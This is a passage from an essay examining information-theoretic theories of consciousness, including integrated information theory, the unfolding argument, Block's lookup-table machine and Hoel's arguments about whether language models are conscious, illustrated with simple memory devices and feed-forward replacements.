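In these examples, non-trivial closure is positive only where history dependence is zero. This shows that we can infer little about one measure from the other, though the pattern isn't a general law. In the alternating world, the present input already predicts the output, which is why history dependence is zero and largely why non-trivial closure is high.

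The theory is also ambiguous about whether the noisy copier is conscious. At one point, Chang and colleagues attribute consciousness to every process with positive N, which would include the noisy copier, since its N is about 0.32 bits. Their formal definition also requires zero flow, which excludes it. But zero flow is a severe requirement. Any real oscillator drifts and eventually loses step with the world unless something corrects it. Chang and colleagues suggest that a conscious process could let in just enough information to correct its errors, but that information is a flow, so the formal definition seems to exclude realistic models of the world.

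An older measure by some of the researchers who developed closure doesn't distinguish the two devices either. *Autonomy* (2008), by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, proposes measuring how much a system's present state reveals about its next state to someone who already knows the environment's history. The measure is meant for systems that cannot influence their environment, and neither device can. The history of the alternating world already determines both devices' values, so both have an autonomy of 0.

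In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) recall the original suggestion that non-trivial closure might capture modelling regardless of a system's internal structure or whether it contains explicit representations. That generality is attractive for a theory meant to cover more than brains, and it also explains why the copier qualifies.

On this theory, whether a simple memory device is conscious depends on its surroundings. A latch that stores random bits isn't conscious, but a clock that keeps step with day and night would be, as long as nothing outside it improved the prediction of its next state. Chang and colleagues don't discuss devices this simple, though they intend their definitions to apply to any system. They expect high levels of consciousness only in complex systems with complex environments.

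Chang and colleagues are more troubled by the problem of counting consciousnesses. Two independent conscious processes, taken together with their two environments, also satisfy the definition, so the theory can't determine whether there are two small consciousnesses, one larger one, or all three. Dreams are also difficult to explain, because a sleeper's experience seems to depend little on the surroundings. Chang and colleagues speculate that the rest of the brain serves as the conscious process's environment during a dream.

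### Integrated information theory

An experimenter could distinguish the copier from the oscillator by holding the environment constant, because the copier would stop alternating and the oscillator would continue. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, relies on this kind of intervention but applies it to a system's own parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not merely functional, integration.

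The early version used mutual information. To find the effective information from part A of a system to part B, one replaces A's outputs with random noise in which every possible output is equally likely, which maximises their entropy. One then calculates the mutual information between the noise and B's resulting states, repeats the calculation from B to A, and adds the two results.

Suppose two cells, A and B, each take the other's previous value. If a coin toss sets A, B's next value matches it, which gives 1 bit of effective information from A to B. Setting B the same way gives another bit, for a total of 2 bits. Now suppose there are two such pairs with no connection between them. The effective information between the pairs is 0 bits, because neither pair affects the other. A system's integrated information, written Φ, is the effective information across its weakest division, which is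 chosen after adjusting for the size of the parts. The four cells together therefore have a Φ of 0, although each pair has a Φ of 2 bits.

Researchers can't set every part of a living brain to a random state, so they have also defined measures that use recorded activity. One such measure is the information that the whole system's past state gives about its present state, minus the information that each part's past gives about its own present. If the swapping pair starts in a random state, the whole gives 2 bits and each part alone gives none, so the difference is again 2 bits.

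But recorded activity can mislead, as it did with the visitor who always repeated their first press. If both cells in the swapping pair start at 0, they stay at 0. The record then contains no uncertainty, so the measure is 0 bits even though the connections are unchanged. Two separate oscillators that happen to run in step cause a different error. The pair's past gives 1 bit about its present, and each oscillator's past gives 1 bit about its own present. Subtracting both individual amounts counts the shared information twice and gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit.

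These failures matter because the theory is about what a system's parts can do to one another, not how often particular states occur. Current versions therefore put the system into each of its possible states, work out the probabilities of what follows, and use these to calculate the present state's causes and effects. They also no longer use mutual information to measure how much the whole exceeds its parts.

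The change also affects feed-forward systems. If cell A sets cell B and B has no connection back to A, the early measure gives 1 + 0 = 1 bit. Later versions cut the connections that run in one direction across a division of the system, then compare the system's causes and effects before and after. Φ reflects the cut that makes the least difference. A feed-forward system can always be divided into earlier and later parts with no connections running backwards, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero. In a loop, every one-way cut removes at least one connection. *The unfolding argument* describes theories of this kind as holding that feed-forward systems are never conscious and systems with feedback always are.

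Integrated information theory can rank a device that stores one bit above a device that stores 20. An ordinary electronic latch stores one bit in two gates that feed each other, so it forms a loop and has some integrated information. A 20-step delay made of a row of cells, each passing its bit to the next, stores 20 bits but has no integrated information because it is feed-forward. If each cell is itself a latch, however, the theory may imply 20 tiny conscious systems instead of one. When candidate systems overlap, its exclusion rule allows only one to be conscious, at whatever scale gives the most integrated information.

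Proponents of integrated information theory explicitly accept that very simple systems can have a little consciousness. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, notes this when describing the objection that many theories, taken literally, apply to networks of a dozen or so neurons. Accepting this makes the theory consistent, but it also means critics cannot use the latch as a counterexample, because the two sides disagree about whether it is conscious at all.

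A device can get a high score while doing very little, which is harder to accept. One example is a network of n neurons in which neuron j adds 2^j to every neuron's total if its own total was zero or more, and subtracts 2^j if it was negative. The highest-numbered neuron outweighs all the others together, so within two steps every neuron has the same total, either positive or negative. That total then stays the same, so in the long run the network stores one bit.

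Each combination of additions and subtractions produces a different total. If random noise replaces the outputs of k neurons, all k random choices can be worked out from any remaining neuron's total, which gives k bits. Replacing the outputs of the remaining n − k neurons gives n − k bits in the other direction. By the early measure, Φ is therefore n bits across any division, or 1,000 bits for a network of 1,000 neurons. If the observer records only whether each neuron's total is negative, each neuron can provide at most 1 bit, and Φ is at most 2 bits however large the network is. Φ depends on which variables the observer chooses. The theory recommends choosing the description that gives the highest Φ, and here that is the one using exact totals.

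This example concerns the early measure, and its figures don't apply to current versions. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021) makes a related criticism of how the measure is interpreted, arguing that Φ measures how effectively a differentiated network transfers information throughout itself, and that identifying this with consciousness is a mistake.

Integrated information theory and information closure theory also make different predictions about damage. Chang and colleagues consider a densely connected network cut in half. Integrated information theory predicts two consciousnesses, because the parts within each half still interact strongly. Under information closure theory, the cut might destroy the closure and leave both halves unconscious. Chang and colleagues call this prediction premature because nobody has yet modelled such a case in detail.

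### Kolmogorov theory

Shannon's measures depend on probabilities, so they describe what happens on average over many possible messages. Algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity applies to a single message and is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first million decimal digits of π look random, and an estimate based on how often each digit occurs would be about 3.3 million bits. But a short program can print them all, so their algorithmic complexity is low. A typical record of a million coin tosses has no such program, and its complexity is about a million bits.

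Two messages can also have mutual algorithmic information, which is how much shorter the shortest program for one message becomes when it can read the other. A particular record of a million coin tosses and an exact copy share about a million bits of it, whereas their Shannon mutual information is zero unless other records were possible.

Giulio Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory connects consciousness with both quantities. As Wiese describes it, a conscious brain produces signals that look complex but come from simple models. These signals also correspond to sensory input, so the input is easier to compress given the brain's response, which means that the mutual algorithmic information between input and response is high.

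The two requirements are related, because the complexity of the brain's signals limits how closely they can correspond to the input. Two messages can't share more information than either contains, so if a simple program generates the signals, they can share only a few bits with the input.

A simple memory device can meet the requirement of correspondence almost perfectly. A one-step delay outputs its input shifted by one place, so a program that can read the output needs only the last input symbol to reconstruct the whole input. Correspondence alone therefore can't make a system conscious. If the input is the digits of π, the output also looks complex while having a short description, so the delay seems to meet both requirements even though it can't calculate π.

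To exclude the delay, the theory has to require the simple model to be inside the system, not just in the source of its input. An experimenter could test for this by stopping the input. A system with a program for π could continue the sequence, while the delay would have nothing more to pass on. The oscillator and the copier differ in a similar way, and both cases show that a correspondence between signals is not enough to locate its cause.

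Algorithmic complexity is also difficult to measure, because no program can calculate it for every message. Compression software can give an upper limit, but a message it fails to shorten may still have a short program that nobody has found.

Wiese uses the theory mainly to clarify the information generation hypothesis. He traces its two requirements, simplicity and correspondence, to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that the brain minimises free energy, a quantity that increases with the complexity of the brain's model and decreases with the accuracy of its predictions. Greater accuracy increases the Shannon mutual information between sensory input and internal responses. Both requirements would then follow from minimising free energy.

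### Information passed from past to future

Revach and Salti (2022), in *Consciousness as the Temporal Propagation of Information*, apply Shannon's model of a sender and a receiver to a single system at two times, with the past system as the sender and the future system as the receiver. They propose that a system is more conscious the more its own past states determine its future states and the less its environment does. New input determines what happens next in a low-level process, while in a highly conscious one, thoughts and sensations lead to further thoughts and sensations.

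This makes consciousness a matter of degree. Revach and Salti think that reflexes and deliberate decisions also differ in degree, and that processes usually called unconscious have lower levels of the same property. They suggest that a continuous history of interaction with the environment can explain volition, awareness of the body's boundaries, and the sense of being the same person over time.

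Of these accounts, Revach and Salti's is the closest to the idea that a system must carry something forward, but it doesn't yet define a measure. They write that the information a system transmits to itself is high when entropy is low. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a system that is always in the same state has zero entropy and transmits 0 bits. The statement makes sense if "entropy" means the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the present state is known. Even then, the system must have many possible states to transmit much information.

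The last column of the table shows the most obvious candidate for such a measure, the information that the present state gives about the next. This is 1 bit for the oscillator in either world. Like active information storage, it is also 1 bit for the copier in the alternating world, even though that bit comes from the world, so a satisfactory measure would have to involve intervention. A further problem is that a computer memory chip holding a billion random bits unchanged for a second passes a billion bits from its past to its future, probably far more reliably than any brain could.

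Revach and Salti don't discuss simple memory devices. They could exclude a memory chip because it perceives nothing, since they expect experience to arise in systems that continuously perceive their surroundings and build a model of the regularities they find. But then the distinction between brains and chips would depend mostly on the model, and they have not specified how good it must be. They propose to investigate this in simulations by giving artificial neural networks senses and observing whether the networks begin to behave as if they had a body with boundaries and a concept of themselves.

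## Systems with the same behaviour and different internal organisation

Two systems that respond identically to every sequence of inputs have the same history dependence and need the same minimum number of internal states, but their integrated information can differ. Consciousness researchers have used pairs of systems that behave the same but are wired differently both to explain integrated information theory and to argue against it.

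### Unfolding a loop

An alarm starts ringing when someone presses a button, and never stops. It needs only one cell, which is on if the button is down now or if the cell was on a moment ago. Because the cell's state depends on its own previous state, it can store one bit indefinitely.

A row of k delay cells can imitate this alarm for a while. The first cell records each press, and at every step each cell passes its bit to the next. The bell rings if the button is down now or if any cell contains a press. No part affects an earlier part, so the device is a feed-forward system. After a press at moment 0, it rings from moment 0 to moment k, just as the original does. At moment k + 1 the row no longer contains the press, and the bell stops.

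If a coin toss decides whether someone presses the button at moment 0, and nobody touches it afterwards, both alarms have a history dependence of 1 bit from moment 1 to moment k. The feed-forward alarm is therefore not a reactive system. It stores the press in a bit that moves along the row. At moment k + 1, history dependence falls to 0 for the feed-forward alarm but stays at 1 bit for the alarm with the loop.

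Engineers can unfold more complicated systems by building a separate copy of every part for each time step. The copy for step 5 takes from the copy for step 4 whatever the original would have taken from its own previous state, so signals only pass forwards. The number of parts needed grows with the length of time covered. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, according to Tononi and Koch (2015) in *Consciousness*. Unfolding a brain for one minute in one-millisecond steps would take 60,000 copies, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ cells.

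A long enough test can rule out a row of delay cells of any given length. If the alarm is still ringing after a million steps, a row would need about a million cells, and an observer who knows that the box is too small to hold that many can rule out a row. But no finite test of a closed box can show by itself that the box contains a loop, because a row as long as the test would produce the same behaviour.

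### Matching systems in integrated information theory

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which set out version 3.0 of integrated information theory, compares a recurrent network with an unfolded one that behaves identically for at least four time steps. The networks receive one of nine possible inputs at each step, so the match covers 9⁴, or 6,561, input sequences. To give the unfolded network a memory of x steps, the researchers passed the state of each relevant element along a chain of x nodes. The unfolded network needed many more elements and connections than the recurrent one, and its first stage had to run faster to make up for the extra layers.

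The recurrent network has some integrated information in every state, and the unfolded one has none. According to the theory, the recurrent network is therefore conscious and the unfolded one is a "zombie". Oizumi and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell from a system's input-output behaviour alone whether it is conscious.

Their unfolded feed-forward network contains chains that carry inputs from earlier steps, and those inputs affect its current behaviour. It therefore has internal states in the sense that matters for history dependence, though it has no loops. This contradicts their claim that the momentary external input entirely determines every element of a feed-forward network, whereas an integrated system can act on its internal states.

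Version 4.0 of the theory compares three electronic tollbooths that each open after eight coins. Each has three two-state cells, giving it eight states, and moves to the next state when a coin arrives. Only the wiring between the cells differs, and the example doesn't depend on a time limit or extra parts. The theory gives one tollbooth a Φ of 21.01 and another a Φ of 3.64. In the third, one cell affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the theory counts the tollbooth as two smaller conscious systems instead of one.

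The three systems are the same by every behavioural measure. If a coin arrives at every step and the observer starts watching at a random point in the count, each has a history dependence of about 0.54 bits once the record is long enough to include an opening. Each also needs eight states to keep count.

### Hanson and Walker's construction

Unfolding makes a system larger, so the recurrent system's higher Φ might simply measure how efficiently it does the same job. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, tried to rule out this explanation by finding feed-forward systems with exactly as many states as the recurrent ones they replace.

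Hanson and Walker's simplest example has two cells, each of which reads both cells at every step. One is an AND gate, which comes on if both cells were on, and the other is an OR gate, which comes on if at least one was. They built the replacement by relabelling the four states. The replacement's first cell copies its own previous value, and its second is an OR gate that reads both cells. Each row of the table pairs a state of the original with the matching state of the replacement.

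| Original (AND, OR) | Original's next state | Replacement (COPY, OR) | Replacement's next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both systems follow the same pattern, in which three states never change and the fourth turns into one of those three. The original has a positive Φ in every state, but the replacement has a Φ of 0 because its second cell does not affect its first.

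The replacement still has a memory, because a cell that copies its own previous value is a latch and can hold its bit forever. "Feed-forward" here means that there are no loops between cells, although a cell may affect itself. Suppose the original's OR gate drives a bell. The replacement's second cell can drive the same bell, since it matches the OR gate in every row of the table. If all four starting states are equally likely, the bell has a history dependence of about 0.81 bits in both systems once they have settled. The example therefore removes the feedback between parts but keeps the internal state. It needs no time limit because the cells keep their contents, unlike a row of delay cells.

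The same is true of the larger example, which replaces a recurrent system of three gates. One cell of the replacement switches at every step, a second keeps its bit forever, and the last copies the second.

The method works only if one can divide a system's states into two equal groups so that states in the same group always move to the same group, and can keep halving the groups in this way until every state is alone. Suppose a two-cell system cycles through three of its four states and stays put in the fourth. However one pairs the states, one pair contains two states from the cycle, and at the next step one of them stays in the pair while the other leaves it. This system therefore has no feed-forward replacement of the same size. Hanson and Walker accept that, at a given size, sufficiently complex computations require feedback.

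For such cases they rely on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which guarantees that any finite automaton can be replaced by components that affect one another in only one direction. But the components may need more than two states each. When the input doesn't change, a two-state cell that reads only itself either stays in one state or alternates between the two. Each later cell can at most double the length of the repeating pattern that reaches it. A one-way arrangement of two-state cells can therefore produce only patterns whose length is a power of two, so it cannot keep the beacon flashing at every third step. The beacon needs a component with at least three states, and if that component consists of two-state cells, some of them must form a loop. A tollbooth that opened after six coins would have the same problem.

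Hanson and Walker conclude that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to systems whose states change in the same pattern, because the only mathematical difference between such systems is how their states are labelled. They acknowledge the alternative view, adopted by integrated information theory, that the wiring itself matters. Calling the difference a matter of labels makes that view sound arbitrary, but two such systems would have different physical connections, and cutting one of those connections would have different effects. Their stronger point is that nobody has explained how to test whether those differences affect experience.

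### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog turned that problem into a general objection in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Their target is causal structure theories, which make consciousness depend on how a system's parts affect one another. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists have to test theories of consciousness against what subjects report or otherwise do.
2. Every recurrent system has feed-forward counterparts with the same input-output behaviour, and the reverse is also true.
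3. Systems with the same input-output behaviour give the same results in any experiment that doesn't measure their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't take an internal measurement, such as brain activity, as a sign of consciousness in advance, because theories of consciousness disagree about which internal features matter.

Suppose a recurrent system reports seeing red, and its feed-forward counterpart gives the same report. If the reports show that both are conscious, a theory that says consciousness requires feedback is false. If the theory's defenders say that the counterpart is not conscious, no experiment can show whether they are right. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or unscientific.

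*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), a later paper by Hanson and Walker, states that a feed-forward system can perfectly emulate the behaviour of any conscious system with feedback. This claim needs some qualification. A row of delay cells can emulate such a system only for a limited time, and the Krohn–Rhodes method needs components that hold their own state. The time limit may not matter much to the argument, since every experiment has a finite length. But anyone who relies on emulation for an unlimited time has to explain why a loop inside a component doesn't count as feedback.

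Many defenders of causal structure theories reject the demand to test a theory by behaviour alone. In a 2019 reply, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun called for going "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". Tononi and Koch had already given reasons to distrust behaviour as evidence of experience. A sleepwalker may walk and talk even though it is doubtful that she experiences anything, and a motionless sleeper may be having a vivid dream. Tononi and Koch start from features of their own experience, such as its unity, and work out what a physical system would need for its experience to have those features. They then check the results in cases where people's reports are trustworthy.

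The cerebellum, for example, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but people who lose nearly all of it don't complain that they are less conscious. Integrated information theory attributes this to the cerebellum's many small modules, which work largely independently. Oizumi and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated the brain magnetically and recorded its electrical activity. The brain's ability to integrate information broke down in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in some brain-damaged patients. On this approach, evidence from humans supports the theory, which scientists can then apply to unfolded networks, where they can't check directly whether the networks are conscious.

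Herzog, Schurger and Doerig replied in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument* that a person's experience becomes scientific data only when it affects something measurable, such as a report. People may be certain of their own experience, but they can't tell from this whether it depends on feedback in their brains.

That seems right, though the defenders' evidence still has some value. Experiments on people can count against the theory, as they would if anaesthesia abolished consciousness and left feedback intact. But they can't separate feedback from whatever feedback enables the brain to do. One theorist might hold that consciousness requires loops, and another that it requires the sustained, flexible processing that loops support in brains. They would agree about every ordinary human subject but disagree about an unfolded brain, which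 would give the same reports whichever of them was right. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by their simplicity or their fit with other knowledge. Defenders of causal structure theories can do the same, but their conclusion about the unfolded brain would then depend on those considerations and not on a test.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel widened the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They distinguished what a theory predicts about a subject's experience, usually from internal data, from what an experimenter infers about it, usually from reports. If the two are independent, one can replace the subject with a system that gives the same reports but has different internal workings, for example through unfolding or with a lookup table. The prediction then changes but the inference doesn't, so they no longer match. A theory is untestable if its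 predictions and the experimenter's inferences depend strictly on each other, because they can never disagree.

### Lookup tables

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a stored list. Its programmers have written a sensible next remark for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine can seem as intelligent as its programmers, but it works nothing out. Block used it to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

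The common claim that lookup tables have no memory is true only of a table that looks up its reply using the latest remark alone. Such a table is a reactive system, which can be shown by asking it "And what did I say before that?" on two occasions after different remarks, because it gives the same reply both times. Block's machine looks up its reply using the whole conversation so far, so it must store the conversation, or at least its place in the list, and it has positive history dependence.

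The stored state can be much smaller than the list. Suppose the visitor chooses one of 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the machine's replies are fixed. The list then needs 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries for the tenth reply alone, but the machine can keep track of the nine earlier remarks in about 90 bits. Nearly everything that makes the conversation sensible is in the fixed list. Similarly, an optimal policy can reflect a great deal about its environment without holding any of it in memory.

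The criterion correctly counts both this machine and a person who gave exactly the same replies as having a memory. It doesn't show whether either understands the conversation, because understanding, if it is more than giving the right replies, isn't part of the record.

The same machine would look reactive if the visitor gave it a full transcript at every turn, because the conversation so far would be part of the input. Much of the recent argument about tables depends on whether the record of the conversation is inside or outside the system.

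### Static systems and learning systems

Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses lookup tables to argue that current language models are not conscious. His argument concerns a basic model whose connections are fixed after training. In principle, a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model's input-output function to any desired accuracy, and a lookup table can then replace that network.

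Hoel then argues that a theory of consciousness is falsified if it counts the model as conscious and the table as unconscious, because its predictions differ while the behaviour that an experimenter would use as evidence stays the same. A theory that counts both as conscious must rely on input-output behaviour alone, since a table has almost no internal workings. Hoel calls such a theory trivial, because its predictions come from the same data as the experimenter's inferences and so can never be wrong. He concludes that no testable and informative theory could count the model as conscious and therefore, assuming that a testable and informative theory of consciousness exists, that the model isn't conscious.

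The charge of triviality goes too far, because two people can draw different conclusions from the same data. For example, a theory that counted every system with positive history dependence as conscious would rely entirely on input-output behaviour. It would imply that the lamp with the push switch is conscious, and an experimenter who looked for reports of experience would disagree. The theory is therefore testable, though wrong. Hoel's objection properly applies to theories that identify consciousness with the same behaviour that experimenters take as evidence for it.

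A defender of causal structure theories would also reject, for the same reasons, the other half of the argument, which assumes that behaviour is the only evidence about whether a language model is conscious. On that assumption, an internal difference between the model and the table could never justify judging one conscious and the other not.

Hoel thinks humans may escape the problem because they never stop learning. He defines a static system as one that can't give different outputs to the same input at different times, ignoring randomness and internal changes that inputs didn't cause. A static table can't replace a system that learns, because the learner's response to the same input changes. He also cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and others that a static feed-forward network can't replace a recurrent network whose connections change with experience.

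His definition is close to that of a reactive system. The two differ on the beacon, which Hoel would classify as static because no input changes its count, although its flashes depend on an internal state. The lamp with the push switch is not static, since the same press sometimes turns it on and sometimes off. Hoel doesn't claim that the lamp is conscious, because he proposes continual learning as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. But his formal result, that no static system can replace a learner, holds even for the lamp, whose "learning" consists of flipping one bit.

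Hoel argues that giving the table the whole history along with each new input wouldn't make it a proper replacement for the learner, because its inputs would then differ from the learner's. He also objects to using a series of tables, one for each stage of learning, because somebody would have to keep monitoring the learner to know which table to use. He treats language models in the same way. Each time the user writes something, the software gives the whole conversation to an unchanged network, so in his view the model only mimics learning by means of an external memory.

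This is correct if the boundary encloses only the network. But a person's memory of a conversation is inside the person, so a fair comparison would put the table's record inside the table's box. Block's machine then receives one remark at a time, as a person does, and its response to the same remark depends on what came before, so it isn't static by Hoel's definition. He allows that a replacement might be valid if it learns by changing its own internal memory, and says he hasn't ruled out every replacement for a learning system.

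A theory based on learning must therefore specify whether Block's machine meets its condition for consciousness, at least when the machine replaces a person in a conversation of limited length. If keeping one's place in a list is enough, the machine meets the condition as well as a person does. If the theory requires a different kind of learning, such as changes spread throughout a brain, two systems can behave identically while only one has that kind, which is the mismatch Hoel uses against other theories. He suggests that a form of learning with no separate memory to read and write might be impossible to replace, but he doesn't claim to have shown this.

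In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) concedes that engineers could invalidate his earlier proof by adding a minimal amount of learning to a deployed model. He proposes instead to build artificial networks to which as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply. A lookup table is the fixed reference point at the bottom of this scale, because it has almost no internal structure for a theory to refer to. Engineers can move a system towards that point by converting a recurrent network into a feed-forward one, or by training a shallower network to reproduce the original's outputs. Replacing separate parts with small connected tables moves the system less far than replacing all of it with one large table.

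These changes are meant to preserve a model's behaviour, exactly or approximately, so an exact replacement would leave its dependence on history unchanged. If the original remembers a user's name between messages, the replacement must also keep the name or receive it again with the next message. Hoel can therefore reduce the internal organisation that theories of consciousness refer to, but not remove the internal states that the behaviour requires.

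### Whether behaviour is evidence of consciousness

These examples raise doubts about behavioural tests for consciousness, but not everyone thinks the doubts are serious. Stefano Palminteri and Charley Wu defended behavioural tests in 2025. They argue that cognitive scientists already infer hidden mental processes from behaviour, positing mental states to explain what they observe. In their view, examining a machine's architecture may help to show that it is conscious, but isn't necessary. Behaviour also doesn't have to prove that the machine is conscious, because in Bayesian reasoning evidence can make a hypothesis more probable without making it certain. They expect researchers to keep improving the tests, as in any other science.

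Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, reply that a big enough input-output table could pass any such test by storing the response expected of a conscious subject in each experimental condition. They add that Bayesian reasoning can't turn an insufficient reason into a sufficient one. In their view, to attribute consciousness to a machine, researchers need a theory about the processes that produce behaviour and evidence from inside the machine that those processes occur.

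They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that deciding whether a model has a given behavioural property takes a number of observations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the behaviour. An observer who assumes nothing about the underlying processes therefore can't collect enough data. A closed box with a rare sequence of button presses is a small example of the same problem.

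Vorobeva and colleagues' objection to Bayesian reasoning doesn't apply to Palminteri and Wu, who don't claim that behaviour is logically sufficient. A doctor can reasonably diagnose an illness from symptoms that another illness might also cause. Vorobeva and colleagues also write that behaviour can be a necessary condition for inferring consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with their example of locked-in patients, who are conscious but can't show it in the usual ways.

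By Bayes' rule, a system's behaviour changes the odds between two hypotheses about it only if that behaviour is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an observer is talking to a hidden system that might be a person, Block's machine, or a simple program that responds only to the latest remark. A question about something said earlier can rule out the simple program, but it doesn't change the odds between the person and Block's machine, because both would give the same answer.

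Those odds must then come from other knowledge, which is sometimes decisive. Nobody could build a list with 10³⁰ entries, so an observer can safely ignore Block's machine in a long conversation. Physical limits are a weaker reason to rule out a system that compresses a huge amount of human conversation into a network of manageable size, because engineers can build such systems. They give no reason to rule out Hanson and Walker's replacements, which are as small as the originals. Behaviour is good evidence of consciousness in a monkey partly because nobody designed or trained the monkey to imitate conscious people.

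This difficulty doesn't affect the inference to an internal state, because every system that produces the behaviour must have one. An observer can know that something in the alarm has kept a record of the press without knowing whether it is the loop or the row of delay cells. Consciousness could be inferred from behaviour in the same way only if every system that could produce that behaviour were conscious, and defenders of integrated information theory deny this even for behaviour identical to a human's.

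In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) try to represent this disagreement in a single model. They distinguish five levels at which one can describe a system: its behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and its relationship with its surroundings. Theories of consciousness differ over which level matters. In their Bayesian model, evidence of fine-grained organisation carries more weight than evidence of behaviour, because systems with the same inner workings also behave the same way, but systems that behave the same way can have different inner workings. Their illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, which they warn isn't an empirical estimate. The range depends as much on which level an assessor thinks is critical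 as on how they read the evidence.
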